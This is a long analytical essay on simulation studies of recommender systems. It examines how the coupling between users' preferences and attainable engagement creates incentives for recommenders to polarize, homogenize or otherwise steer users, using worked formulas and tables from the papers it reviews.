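| Long run | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Over 30 articles, the original rule yields about 23 clicks. It would have yielded 18 if the reader's opinion had stayed at 0.2, so the change in opinion adds 5 clicks. The decoupled rule yields 22.5 clicks whether the opinion changes or not.

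The reader's opinion still drifts just as far, because the formula for the long-run opinion doesn't contain the click rule. Clicks affect only which kind of article comes to dominate, and the ranges of prejudice that allow one outcome or both are also the same. But the recommender no longer gains clicks by steering the reader toward one outcome rather than another. The reader stuck on −1 articles would now click on 75% of them. Switching to +1 articles would lose one click before the reader's opinion changed sign, and later clicks would not make up for it.

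The formulas also show how much of the original recommender's gain in click rate came from changing the reader's opinion. In another of the paper's examples, the weights are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 and the prejudice is 0.33. When +1 articles dominate, the opinion averages 0.52 and the click rate is 73.4%, compared with 0.22 and 50% for random articles. The same recommendations would have had a click rate of 59.9% if the opinion had stayed at 0.22, so more than half of the 23.4-point improvement comes from the shift in opinion. Under the decoupled rule, all of the improvement comes from matching.

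Rossi and colleagues conclude that a platform can protect opinions by raising ε, but gets fewer clicks as a result. That conclusion doesn't depend on the coupling. If ε rises from 0.05 to 0.25 in this example, the opinion shift caused by personalization falls from 0.30 to 0.17 under either rule. The click rate under the decoupled rule also falls, from 72.5% to 62.5%, only because the reader sees more unwelcome articles. A trade-off between engagement and polarization is therefore poor evidence that polarized users are worth more to a platform.

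### What confirmation bias implies

Rossi and colleagues justify their click rule by confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and interpret evidence in ways that support existing beliefs. They took the formula from a definition of a "biased user" by Pranav Dandekar and colleagues, and list four common-sense properties it satisfies: readers prefer articles on their own side, a reader's interest in an article never falls as their opinion moves toward it, the two sides are symmetric, and a reader who completely agrees with an article is almost certain to click.

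All four properties also hold for a rule without coupling. Suppose readers always click on articles from their own side and click on opposing articles with probability 1 − |o|. A neutral reader clicks on everything, while a reader with opinion 0.6 clicks on every agreeing article and 40% of the others. The bias grows with opinion strength, as in the original, but the best attainable click rate is 1 for everyone. On a random feed, extreme readers would click less than neutral ones.

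Confirmation bias describes which articles a person prefers, not how many they click on when the selection is good. Extreme readers may well click more for another reason, such as caring more about politics, but that requires separate evidence.

The formula is also a doubtful description of confirmation bias once articles can take positions between the extremes, because most people would expect the bias to favour the article closest to the reader's own opinion. The formula multiplies opinion by position, so a reader who leans even slightly to one side is most likely to click on the most extreme article on that side. For example, a reader at 0.2 would click on an article at 0.2 with probability 0.52 and on one at 1 with probability 0.60.

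Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks*, start from the same bias and write it down differently. In their model, opinions x and recommendations u both lie between 0 and 1, and for a single user the probability of engagement is

1 − (x − u)²

A user always clicks on content that perfectly matches their opinion, whatever that opinion is, so a recommender serving one user gains nothing if the opinion changes. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (2026) likewise cites confirmation bias and measures satisfaction by the distance between opinion and content. Other models avoid the problem by giving every user a preference vector of the same length.

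Coupling reappears in Sprenger and colleagues' model for a different reason. Their recommender has to show everyone the same item, as a television channel does. With one user at 0.2 and another at 0.8, its best recommendation is 0.5, which each accepts with probability 0.91. If both users held the opinion 0.5, each would accept with certainty. The recommender therefore has an incentive to create agreement. The psychological premise is the same as before, and the incentive comes from the modellers' choice of a different formula and a different way of delivering content.

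### Likes and watch time in one model

Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, use both kinds of formula at once. Their 500 simulated users have opinions between −1 and 1 and watch short videos, each with a stance on the same scale. Whether a user likes a video depends on the difference between opinion and stance. How much of it the user watches depends on their product:

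share watched = 1 / (1 + e^(−5 × opinion × stance))

A neutral user watches half of every video, whatever its stance. A user at 1 watches 99% of a video at 1. A user at 0.5 watches 78% of a video at 0.5 and 92% of a video at 1. Watch time therefore depends on the user's opinion in the same way as clicks in the earlier model. Davidson and Ye say that their rule agrees with "findings from Rossi et al." that extreme opinions increase engagement, but the citation adds no evidence because Rossi et al. assumed this in their click rule.

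Likes behave differently. By the paper's formula, a user with any opinion likes a perfectly matching video more than 99.9% of the time, so the like rate for matched videos doesn't depend on opinion when the platform has a full range of content. It depends on opinion very strongly when the platform has only videos at −1 and +1, because a neutral user then likes less than 2% of them, while a user at either extreme likes nearly all of those on their own side.

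In simulations, Davidson and Ye varied the number of stances available, spacing them evenly from −1 to +1. With only the two extreme stances, users moved strongly to the two ends of the scale, and both likes and watch time exceeded 90% of their maximum. When a single neutral video was added, it went viral, opinions gathered around it, and polarization fell. With 11 or more stances, most users could find one near their initial opinion, and opinions changed little.

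These results depend partly on the recommender, which in this experiment gave half its weight to what was popular with all users. It also chose videos by their past success and didn't plan ahead, so the movement of opinions is again drift. Still, the results suggest that the extreme outcomes in the original two-article model are due in good part to the lack of a moderate article to recommend.

When the neutral video went viral, the average share watched fell to about 50%, as low as with random videos, even though users' liking for what they saw was almost as high as it could be. Davidson and Ye acknowledge that, because of how they defined the watch rate, neutral content had lower engagement however well it matched the user. They suggest a better formula for future work. Until someone tries one, the lower watch time of moderate users in this model should not count as a result.

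### A product on a scale from 0 to 1

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes recommendation in terms of control theory, the mathematics of regulating a system through feedback. In its example, opinions run from 0 (strong disinterest) to 1 (strong interest), and the recommender shows content at 1 to everyone above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone below. Users who start close together on either side of 0.5 move to opposite ends of the scale. The paper assumes that engagement is proportional to opinion times recommendation. In 200 simulations of 100 users over 30 steps, more random content reduced both polarization and engagement.

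Because the formula uses multiplication, a user at 0 who sees content at 0 provides no engagement, despite matching it perfectly. A recommender that maximized this formula would show everyone content at 1. All users would then move toward 1, where engagement is highest, and there would be no polarization. The trade-off in the simulation exists because its recommender follows a fixed rule that doesn't maximize the stated measure.

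De Pasquale and colleagues call it a simplifying assumption that engagement depends only on alignment, and note that people sometimes engage with content they find offensive or enraging. It is hard to say in advance how this would change the coupling. If partisans click on their opponents' articles as well as their own, they may be even more valuable to a recommender than the product implies. If moderates also click on things that annoy them, the difference between the two groups may shrink.

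### When penalties outweigh the product

*Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) does give its recommender a long horizon. The recommender maximizes total engagement, again measured as opinion times recommendation, minus penalties for polarized opinions, for moving opinions away from where they would otherwise have settled, for strong recommendations, and for showing very different content to people who are connected. Opinions and recommendations are unbounded.

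For one user and one topic, with a neutral starting point, the net reward at any moment is

w × x × u − r × u² − q × x²

where x is the opinion, u the recommendation, w the weight on engagement, r the penalty on strong recommendations and q the combined penalty on opinions away from neutral. For a given opinion, the best recommendation is u = wx/(2r). Substituting it gives the best attainable net reward:

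(w²/(4r) − q) × x²

Mariano and Frasca require the cost, which is the net reward with its sign reversed, to be "positive definite", meaning it must be above zero for every combination of opinion and recommendation except when both are zero. In this simple case, the condition is q > w²/(4r). They present it as a check that the design problem is mathematically sound, but it can also be interpreted in terms of coupling. If the condition holds, extreme opinions are worth less to the recommender than neutral ones. If q is too small, they are worth more, by an amount that grows with the square of the opinion. The condition always fails for a platform that rewards engagement and places no penalty on opinions.

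One of their examples has w = 6 and r = 1, so q has to exceed 9. It has two topics, one with q = 8 and one with q = 10, and the table adds the case in between. In all three cases, the opinion would decay without recommendations. But the recommendation with the highest immediate reward is 3x, three times as extreme as the user, and a recommender that kept making it would make the opinion grow exponentially.

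| Penalty q | Best net reward at opinion x | What a long-horizon recommender does |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | x² | Lets the opinion grow, since the reward grows with it |
| 9 | 0 | Recommends 3x, and the opinion grows |
| 10 | −x² | Recommends about 0.59x, and the opinion returns to neutral |

With q = 8, the user becomes more profitable as their opinion moves further from neutral. Mariano and Frasca say the total has a finite upper limit that no policy reaches. That is correct if the opinion must eventually return to neutral. Without that requirement, always recommending 3x earns x² at every moment while x keeps growing, so the total has no limit.

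The case of q = 9 is decoupled, so no plan can beat matching, but matching still drives the opinion toward infinity, even though this drift brings no gain. The paper includes a similar example with two linked topics, in which the optimal policy does not respond to the diverging opinions because they do not affect the objective.

With q = 10, planning ahead helps. A myopic recommender would still choose 3x and push the user outward. The long-horizon recommender gives up some immediate reward to bring the user back to neutral, where the penalties are lower. It also steers the user, but toward moderation, because the designers made moderate users the most rewarding to serve.

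*Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026), a longer version of the work, classifies what can go wrong when the condition fails and calls this classification a set of "design guardrails". In one example, no best policy exists because the recommender can always increase its reward by letting an opinion fade more slowly. If it lets an opinion of 1 fade at a rate of 10% per unit of time, its total reward is 0.95. At 1%, the total rises to 0.995, but if the opinion never fades, the total is zero.

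The longer version also adds a penalty for recommendations that are far from the user's current opinion. For a single user, this penalty can reverse the coupling. With q = 8, a penalty of (u − x)² changes the best attainable net reward from x² to −x², because the recommender no longer gains as much from content three times as extreme as the user. A follow-up, *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026), assumes that the condition holds and designs recommenders that need information about only part of the network. It still uses the product to measure engagement.

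How much protection users need from such penalties depends on whether the product is the right measure. The first of these papers cites Sprenger and colleagues as a precedent for it, but their formula is based on squared distance, and

−(x − u)² = 2xu − x² − u²

This formula combines the product with penalties on extreme opinions and extreme recommendations. In Mariano and Frasca's notation, w is 2 and both r and q are 1, so q equals w²/(4r) exactly. If real engagement followed this formula, a recommender for individual users would have no incentive to make them more extreme, even if the designer added no penalties.

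## Simulators in which some topics have better content

Most of the researchers behind the simulations described so far were looking for harm. Engineers at Google Research instead built similar simulated users to show that a recommender can do better by planning ahead. Their recommenders also get more reward by changing what users like, again because of how the engineers designed those users.

In *RECSIM*, Ie, Hsu and colleagues (2019) describe RecSim, a platform for building simulated users and testing recommenders on them. They don't expect its sample environments to reproduce real behaviour faithfully, and they advise against using them as general benchmarks. The most relevant sample, the interest-evolution environment, comes from *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, where Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019) used it to test SlateQ, a learning method for recommenders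 that show several items at once.

Ten candidate items and three places allow 120 different slates, and a real platform has far too many to evaluate one by one. SlateQ assumes that a user picks at most one item and that only the picked item affects what happens next. The long-term value of a slate is then

sum over items of P(user picks the item) × long-term value of the item

so the recommender only has to learn values for single items. This would be just as useful if no user's preferences ever changed. But a test of whether planning ahead pays needs users with whom it can pay.

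### Twenty topics and a budget of time

Each simulated user has an interest between −1 and 1 in each of 20 topics, and the recommender can see these interests. Every document belongs to one topic. Fourteen topics have low average quality, spread evenly from −3 to 0, and six have high average quality, from 0 to 3. The user sees a document's topic before choosing it but learns its quality only afterwards, so interest alone determines what the user picks. The user can also decline the whole slate.

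A session starts with a budget of 200 units of time. A declined slate uses half a unit, and a document uses

4 − (0.9 / 3.4) × 4 × quality

units, or about 1.06 fewer for each extra point of quality. The session ends when the budget runs out. Ie and colleagues say they chose this rule so that a long-horizon recommender could increase engagement.

The coupling comes from this budget. Suppose a user picks documents from only one topic, never declines, and produces 4 units of engagement per document. If the topic has a quality of −3, each document uses 7.2 units of the budget, and the session yields about 111 units of engagement. At a quality of 3, each document uses 0.8 units, and the session yields about 971. Users interested in the best topic therefore produce nearly nine times as much engagement as users interested in the worst, although both click equally readily.

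Consuming a document changes a user's interest in its topic. The printed formula has a sign that contradicts the explanation beside it, so the figures here follow the explanation. An interest of 0.5 rises to 0.575 with probability 0.75 and falls to 0.425 with probability 0.25. An interest of −0.5 is more likely to become a stronger dislike than a weaker one. A recommender can therefore build on a mild liking for a good topic, but it will usually fail to turn a dislike into a liking.

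Averaged over 5,000 simulated users, the results were:

| Recommender | Engagement per session | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 159.2 | −0.59 |
| Myopic | 166.3 | −0.54 |
| Best long-horizon | 174.6 | −0.31 |

Planning ahead added 5% to engagement. The gain was 2.4% in a second test, where users looked through the slate from top to bottom, a behavior SlateQ had not been designed for.

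### How much of the gain is steering?

Better documents account for the 5%. Under the budget rule, a document of the average quality the long-horizon recommender achieved uses about 4.3 units, compared with 4.6 for the myopic one, which is enough to explain the longer sessions. But a recommender can raise average quality without changing anybody's interests, by choosing the better documents among those a user would already accept. The myopic recommender isn't rewarded for doing this, because quality affects only how much time the user has left.

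In the platform paper, Ie and colleagues say that users' interests shift toward higher-quality topics if the recommender learns which topics have more long-term value. The published results include engagement and quality but not users' final interests, so they don't show how much this shift contributed. Running the same recommenders on users whose interests never change would have shown the shift's contribution.

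A rough calculation suggests that steering may have contributed little. A recommender could ignore interests and always show the three highest-quality candidates out of ten. If all topics are equally common, those three have an average quality of about 1.3. If users declined its slates as often as they declined random ones, this recommender would get roughly 260 units per session without trying to influence anyone. The best trained recommender got far less, so either the training stopped well short of the best policy or the experiment differed from the printed rules.

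Two other environments from the same group show that planning ahead can improve results when users' preferences don't change. In one RecSim case study, users have fixed interests that the recommender cannot see. A recommender that tried different topics to learn what each user liked got a click rate of 25.2%, while one that served the average user as well as possible got 17.6%. *Demonstrating Principled Uncertainty Modeling for Recommender Ecosystems with RecSim NG* (Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) simulates content providers who offer less when few people engage with them. A recommender that takes this into account spreads attention a little more widely. Users are more satisfied in the long run because this keeps niche providers active and so changes what is on offer.

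### Cooking videos and prank videos

A smaller example can separate the value of better content from the value of changed tastes. The budget rule stays the same, but there are only two topics, pranks with quality −1 and cooking with quality 1, and the recommender shows one video at a time. The user clicks on prank videos with probability 0.8 and cooking videos with probability 0.4. After watching ten cooking videos, the user comes to prefer cooking, and the two click rates swap.

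A myopic recommender shows pranks, which are twice as likely to get a click. Each prank video the user watches uses 5.06 units of the budget, plus 0.125 for the slates declined along the way, so the session yields 154 units of engagement. The table compares this with showing only cooking videos, first for a user whose tastes are fixed and then for one whose tastes change.

| Videos shown | Qualities −1 and 1 | Both qualities 0 |
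|---|---|---|
| Pranks throughout | 154 | 194 |
| Cooking, fixed tastes | 217 | 168 |
| Cooking, changing tastes | 253 | 188 |

When the topics differ in quality, cooking videos yield 63 more units than prank videos even if the user never learns to like cooking, because declining a video takes little time. The change in tastes adds 36. Someone who saw only the myopic total of 154 and the long-horizon total of 253 might attribute the whole difference of 99 units to steering.

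When the qualities are equal, the recommender does best by showing pranks, and converting the user loses 6 units. The earlier equal-engagement result doesn't apply directly because it assumed interactions of fixed length, but a similar argument based on time works. No recommendation here yields more than 0.97 units of engagement per unit of budget it is expected to use. A budget of 200 therefore yields at most about 194, and showing this user pranks already achieves that.

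Giving all 20 topics the same average quality would preserve more of the original environment. Documents within a topic would still vary in quality, so a long-horizon recommender would still beat a myopic one by picking better documents. Consumption would still strengthen some interests and weaken others. The recommender would also keep a small incentive to change users, because users with stronger or broader interests decline fewer slates. If topics are equally common, any one of them appears among ten random candidates only 40% of the time, so a user who likes just one topic often has nothing to pick. This incentive is much weaker than the one created by quality differences between topics. At a quality of zero, raising the chance of a click from 0.5 to 0.8 increases engagement by only 9%.

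### Chocolate and kale

In RecSim's long-term satisfaction environment, recommendations change how satisfied users are with the service, but not their interests. The environment comes from *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (Mladenov, Meshi et al., 2019). "Chocolate" is content that gets high engagement now but reduces it later, and the paper's examples include manipulative and provocative material. "Kale" gets less engagement now but builds satisfaction.

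The model keeps a running score p of what the user has seen. Each item multiplies the old score by 0.9, then adds 1 for kale or subtracts 1 for chocolate. Satisfaction is

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.25p))

and expected engagement is 8s for chocolate and 2s for kale. The best attainable engagement is therefore 8s, which ranges from about 0.6 for a user who has seen only chocolate to 7.4 for one who has seen only kale. notebook.community's *RecSim Developing an Environment*, a copy of a tutorial for the platform, describes the goal as finding the mix that keeps the user engaged over a long period.

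The next table gives long-run averages calculated from these equations. The last column is for a decoupled version of the model, in which s is fixed at 0.5 in the engagement formula but the user's actual satisfaction still changes as before.

| Feed | Satisfaction | Engagement per item | Engagement per item, decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate only | 0.08 | 0.6 | 4.0 |
| Two kale, then one chocolate | 0.70 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
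| Kale only | 0.92 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

A myopic recommender shows only chocolate in either version. In the original, a long-horizon recommender does better by including kale. Starting from a neutral user, the mixed feed overtakes the chocolate feed at the twelfth item and stays ahead. Without the coupling, the long-horizon recommender would also show only chocolate, and satisfaction would fall to 0.08. Here the coupling makes it profitable to keep users satisfied, and removing it from a real platform to prevent steering would make users worse off.

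Real satisfaction changes far more slowly than this. Mladenov and colleagues put the relevant horizon at up to 10,000 to 100,000 recommendations, so the effect of any single item is tiny and hard to measure. They show that a recommender can learn better when it has to repeat each choice several times in a row. In some tests with noisy estimates of satisfaction, this nearly doubled its performance. The technique makes slow influence easier to learn whether or not the influence is good for the user.

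### A model of compulsive use

In *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) also simulate users who come to spend more time on a platform, but they classify many of these users as addicted. Each simulated user is a reinforcement learner that makes decisions in two ways: by habit, which repeats whatever has been rewarding, and by planning ahead. A fixed weight for each user determines how much habit counts. The user moves among healthy activities, short and long social media sessions, and the unpleasant aftereffects of long ones. A short session has an even chance of turning into a long one.

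The recommender earns 1 point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses 1 when the user rejects it, whatever the user's habits are. But it can make recommendations only while the user is on the platform, so it gets 7.5 times as many chances with a user who spends 150 of 200 steps there as with one who spends 20. Habit therefore affects engagement through the number of recommendations, much as quality does in the interest-evolution environment.

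This recommender is a bandit, though, and doesn't plan. It scores each kind of content by its recent average reward, which doesn't go up just because the user visits more often. The compulsive use that develops is drift, and giving the recommender the same number of chances with every user would probably not prevent it. When the recommender was designed only for engagement, users mostly became addicted if most content was highly addictive for them, and gradually left for healthier activities if most of it was not addictive.

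Livella and colleagues added a second module that gains a point when the user avoids content and loses one for prolonged use. This reduced addiction, but many users eventually stopped using the platform. When both modules learned from every interaction, addiction fell substantially and more users settled into a balance of social media and other activities. Livella and colleagues report that this did not sacrifice engagement.

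### Better service or manipulation

The interest-evolution environment doesn't specify why people stay longer. Ie and colleagues define quality as a document's attractiveness to the average user, apart from its topic, and its only effect in the experiment is to make the time budget last longer. One could rename quality "compulsiveness" and the budget "self-control" without changing any equations. Under those names, the recommender that moved people toward better topics would be moving them toward content they find hard to stop watching.

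There is still a good case for the original names. Users cannot see quality before they choose, so a recommender with access to that information can help them. Someone who watches poor videos out of habit may be glad to be introduced to a better subject, and sessions may well last longer because people enjoy them. In the chocolate and kale model, the recommender that doesn't plan ahead is the one that shows the manipulative content. Mladenov and colleagues consider influencing users part of the "main promise" of reinforcement learning for recommendation, and one of their examples is to "create new interests".

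But these recommenders maximize engagement, and would do so in the same way if it came from compulsion. A session that grows from 200 units to 971 doesn't benefit someone who meant to stop at 200. The Q-learner that polarized its users was also creating stronger interests that increased its reward later. Its designers called this tampering because the interests were partisan, and few people would object if the same policy had taught users to enjoy cooking.

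Both descriptions predict that engagement will rise, so measuring engagement cannot show which is right. Christakopoulou (2025) points out that clicks and viewing time record what users do, which may differ greatly from what they say they want. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) proposes that platforms aim for what users want on reflection, measured through surveys, stated preferences or signals that take deliberate effort to give. A simulation could include such a measure as a variable separate from the recommender's reward. Livella and colleagues do something similar by giving their users their own rewards and counting them as healthy when they follow the policy that is best for them in the long term. The interest-evolution environment has no such measure, so it cannot show whether its users are better off.

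Scoring items by users' initial preferences, as part of Carroll and colleagues' penalty does, would not separate the two cases either. A feed that teaches a prank fan to like cooking is bad by the user's initial tastes and good by their later ones, but so is a feed that successfully radicalizes someone. Asking people what they want on reflection is better than using either set of tastes, although the answer may still depend on whether one asks before or after the recommender has changed them.

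## Models in which every preference can be served equally well

Some simulated users leave a recommender nothing to gain from changing them, because it can please each of them completely from the start. The main example is the model in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, by Dean and Morgenstern. As in Carroll and colleagues' simulation, a user's preferences p and each item q are arrows of length 1, and engagement is the cosine of the angle between them, written p·q. After the user sees item q, the new preferences are

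p + η × (p·q) × q, rescaled to length 1

where η (eta) sets how impressionable the user is. If the user likes the item, p·q is positive and the arrow swings toward q. If the user dislikes it, the arrow swings away. This is a simple version of biased assimilation, the tendency to move toward views one already shares and away from views one rejects.

If a recommender keeps showing the same item, each showing divides the tangent of the angle between user and item by 1 + η. An item less than 90 degrees away therefore ends up as a perfect match, while an item more than 90 degrees away moves the user's preferences to its exact opposite. Dean and Morgenstern conclude that maximizing engagement is almost trivial here, since any item the user likes even slightly will do. For example, an item 60 degrees from the user's preferences earns 0.5 at first, but with η = 0.1, showing it 1,000 times earns only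 about 4.5 less in total than perfect matches throughout.

If the catalogue contains a perfect match for every possible preference, the best attainable engagement is 1 for every user, so the simulation is already decoupled. Recommending the perfect match also doesn't shift the user's preference p, because adding a multiple of p to p changes only its length. A recommender that always shows the perfect match therefore gets the maximum engagement at every step without moving its users. In the decoupled versions of most earlier simulations, users still drifted, although nobody gained from it.

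### A gap of twenty degrees

Real catalogues are finite. If the items closest to a user's preferences are 20 degrees away on either side, the best attainable engagement is cos 20°, or about 0.94. It would be 1 if the user's preferences lined up with either item, so gaps in the catalogue make attainable engagement depend on preferences again.

A recommender that shows the left-hand item every time gets this gain without planning. With η = 0.1, ten showings shrink the angle from 20 degrees to 8 and raise engagement from 0.94 to 0.99. The total shortfall from perfect engagement is about 0.36, however long the interaction lasts. To keep the user where they started, the recommender would have to mix the two items, and engagement would fall short by at least 0.06 per step, or more than 6 over 100 steps.

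Planning ahead adds nothing in this example, since the nearest item yields the most now and also leads to an engagement of 1. An item 45 degrees away on the same side would move the user faster, but showing it once loses 0.23 immediately and saves about 0.03 later. An ordinary matching recommender gets all of the gain from the user's drift.

The same thing happens to a whole population when there are fewer items than users. Users near the same item converge on it and lose their differences, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse. It differs from polarization because the population can end up in many small clusters rather than at two poles.

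Dean and Morgenstern argue that engagement is therefore an unsatisfying goal, and propose rewarding a recommender for keeping p close to its initial value. Always showing the nearest item fails by this standard, because the user ends up 20 degrees from where they started and the recommender loses 0.06 per step indefinitely. For users who become less impressionable over time, they prove that a suitable random mix of items can hold preferences near their starting point, with a total loss that grows only with the logarithm of the interaction's length. The catalogue has to be rich enough, which in this example means having an item on each side of the user's initial preference. Keeping the user's preferences in place in the 20-degree example reduces engagement by 0.06 per step, the same amount the recommender loses under the proposed reward if they move to the nearest item.

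### Interests that reinforce themselves

An earlier model is less neutral than it looks. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, give a user a separate interest μ (mu) in each item, which can be any positive or negative number. In their simulation the user sees five items at a time, out of 100, and clicks on each with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−μ))

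A click changes the user's interest in that item by δ, and a missed click changes it by −δ. Each item has its own δ, drawn at random between −0.01 and 0.01.

Jiang and colleagues call interests degenerate if they move arbitrarily far from where they began. Degeneracy is weak if interests keep reaching new extremes but may return in between, and strong if they move away permanently. For an item the system shows repeatedly, weak degeneracy requires little more than a threshold above which interest always has some chance of rising and below which it always has some chance of falling. Strong degeneracy also requires that each change be limited in size and that, on average, very high interest rise and very low interest fall by at least some fixed amount.

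Interest goes to plus or minus infinity only for the simulated items with a positive δ, about half of them, although the paper reports this for every item. When δ is negative, each click makes the item less attractive and each missed click makes it more so, which pulls interest back toward zero. Those items meet only the condition for weak degeneracy.

The click rule is coupled: a user who is neutral about every item clicks on 2.5 of five items on average, while a user with an interest of 3 in each of five items clicks on about 4.8 of them. The "Optimal Oracle" recommender always shows the five items with the highest δ. Jiang and colleagues say that this maximizes both long-term engagement and the speed of degeneration. It does drive interests to extremes fastest, but the claim about engagement does not follow from their rules. The user will start with a negative interest in about half of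 the items it chooses, and showing those items makes the user dislike them more. The plain "Oracle", which shows whatever the user currently likes best, should end up with more clicks.

One could decouple this model as in Carroll and colleagues' simulation, by dividing the clicks at each step by the most that the recommender could expect from that user. The Oracle would still show the same items, because dividing by a common number doesn't change their ranking, so the user's interests would degenerate just as quickly. In the original simulation, even random recommendations moved interests to extremes, only more slowly. Jiang and colleagues' most effective remedy was to keep adding new items, without changing the reward, so that the system didn't need to show any item indefinitely. With enough new items, the recommenders that explored stopped degenerating, but both oracles still did.

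*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* reaches a compatible conclusion about its bandit algorithm, which treats preferences as fixed. The more the algorithm repeats what has worked and the less it explores, the more it can polarize users.

### Behaviour that converges with nothing to gain

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates 100 users whose preferences never change. Each user knows most of an item's value to them in advance. At every step, each user picks exactly one item, influenced by its value and its position in the recommended list, and never picks the same item twice. The number of interactions is therefore the same whatever the system recommends, so if the recommender were rewarded for that number, no strategy could increase its reward.

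The recommenders include standard methods that learn from past choices and an "ideal" one that knows every item's true value. When the standard methods retrained at every step on choices their own lists had influenced, users' choices became more alike than under the ideal recommender, with no gain in value to the users. The users who lost the most value tended to be those whose choices had become most like their nearest neighbour's. When the standard methods trained only once, the effect was mild and soon faded.

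The size of this effect depends on how one measures similarity. Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the one the recommender scored as most similar, then counted the items they had in common. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) points out that these pairs change whenever the recommender retrains. Pairing users by their true preferences is just as reasonable, and it gave a very different picture of which recommenders homogenize behaviour. But Chaney and colleagues also paired users at random, which doesn't depend on the recommender, and every method except random recommendation still made choices more alike than the ideal did, so their broad result is safer than the one about close neighbours.

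Poorer recommendations caused this homogenization, and the users' preferences did not change. Someone who looked only at what the users consumed might wrongly conclude that their tastes had converged.

*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) is more realistic. It starts from the Amazon purchase histories of 2,191 people and simulates two more years of shopping, retraining the recommender every month. With a probability called the adoption rate, a simulated shopper picks from the recommender's list of 20 items. Otherwise the shopper picks from a mixture of generally popular items, items from their own history and a few unfamiliar ones. Recommended purchases become part of that history and can influence later independent choices. But the simulation copies daily purchase counts from the real data, so a shopper whose habits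 have changed buys exactly as much as before. This makes every kind of shopper equally engaging by construction.

Shoppers' habits still changed. At higher adoption rates, individual shoppers spread their purchases more evenly over the items they bought, while purchases as a whole became more concentrated under most recommenders. Whether shoppers became more alike depended on the algorithm. At full adoption, the average overlap between two shoppers rose by 110% with LightGCN, which uses the network of who bought what. It fell by 33% with NeuMF, a neural network that was the most accurate method.

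In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) corrected part of this account after adding listening data from the music service Last.fm. The earlier paper had compared adoption rates at the end of the simulation. When the researchers instead followed each rate through time, individual diversity fell month after month at every rate, including zero, so recommendations can't be the whole explanation. Part of the fall may come from the measure, which is calculated from everything a person has consumed so far and therefore decreases with repeat purchases of favourites. Homogenization also depended on the data. Average overlap more than doubled under some recommenders on Amazon, but rose by at most about 15% on Last.fm.

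### One item for everyone

The equal-engagement result also had several other conditions, and each creates its own incentive when it fails. These incentives can be compared on a hypothetical site where half the users prefer L articles and half prefer R articles. Every user clicks on the preferred kind with probability 0.8 and on the other kind with probability 0.2, so the two groups are equally engaging.

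A recommender that can identify each user's preference earns a reward of 0.8 per recommendation, and it would earn the same if it turned every R fan into an L fan.

Now suppose that the site has only a front page, which is the same for everyone. Whichever article it shows, it earns 0.5. If all the users preferred L, it would earn 0.8. In general, when a share x of the users prefers L, the best single article earns

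0.2 + 0.6 × (the larger of x and 1 − x)

per user. No individual is more rewarding than another, but a uniform population is more rewarding than a divided one. As in Sprenger and colleagues' model, the incentive is to make people alike, and here it doesn't matter to the site which side wins.

When users are evenly split, the site gives up no reward by converting them. L and R articles both earn 0.5, so the site can choose L and stay with it, and once a few R fans have converted, L is the better choice even for a myopic system. Planning matters when the larger group is also easier to convert. Suppose 55% of users are R fans who convert after ten L articles, and the L fans never change. A myopic site shows R and earns 0.53 indefinitely. A long-horizon site shows L and earns 0.47 for ten steps, then earns 0.8 and makes up the loss within three more steps.

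Whether the site can make people alike depends on the preference dynamics. *A Geometric Model of Opinion Polarization* (2019) studies the updating rule that Dean and Morgenstern later adopted, for a sender who shows everyone the same message as often as it likes. The sender can bring a group of people to a chosen view only if their opinions all fit inside an open hemisphere, meaning strictly on one side of some dividing line through the centre. If L fans and R fans start as exact opposites, every message that attracts one group repels the other. The site then cannot make its audience uniform, even though it would earn more if it could.

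Most large platforms personalize their recommendations, and the better they personalize, the weaker this incentive becomes. It may remain in shared features such as front pages and lists of trending topics.

### Guessing what people like

Suppose next that the site can show each user a different article but doesn't know who prefers what. Every response gives it a clue. An L fan clicks on an L article 80% of the time and ignores an R article 80% of the time, so whichever kind the site shows, the response points to the right group with probability 0.8. The best plan is to show the kind that most of the clues favour. It earns 0.5 on the first recommendation, 0.68 on the second and 0.79 by the tenth. Added up over an interaction of any length, the shortfall from 0.8 comes to at most 5/6 of a click per user. In general, if the two click rates add up to 1 and differ by g, the total cost of learning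 is

1 / (2g)

clicks. This is the most that the site could save by having users whose preferences it already knew.

It could get such users by showing everyone L until the R fans convert. This loses g/2 clicks per user at each step, or 0.3 here, because half of the users are seeing the wrong articles. Conversion loses fewer clicks than learning if conversion takes fewer than 1/g² steps. With click rates of 0.8 and 0.2, it would have to take only one or two steps. With click rates of 0.6 and 0.4, clues are less reliable and each mistake loses fewer clicks, so conversion could take up to 24 steps and still lose fewer clicks than learning.

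Part of Russell's claim about predictable users therefore holds even when every preference can be served equally well. A recommender can gain by making people's preferences easier to learn, even if those people click no more than others once it has learned them. But it gains this way only once per user, whereas if some preferences yield more clicks than others, it gains from steering at every step. The saving from faster learning recurs only if the site has to keep learning. If preferences were redrawn at random every 20 recommendations, at known times, a site with click rates of 0.8 and 0.2 would lose about 0.04 clicks per recommendation, which would give it that much incentive to favor people with settled tastes.

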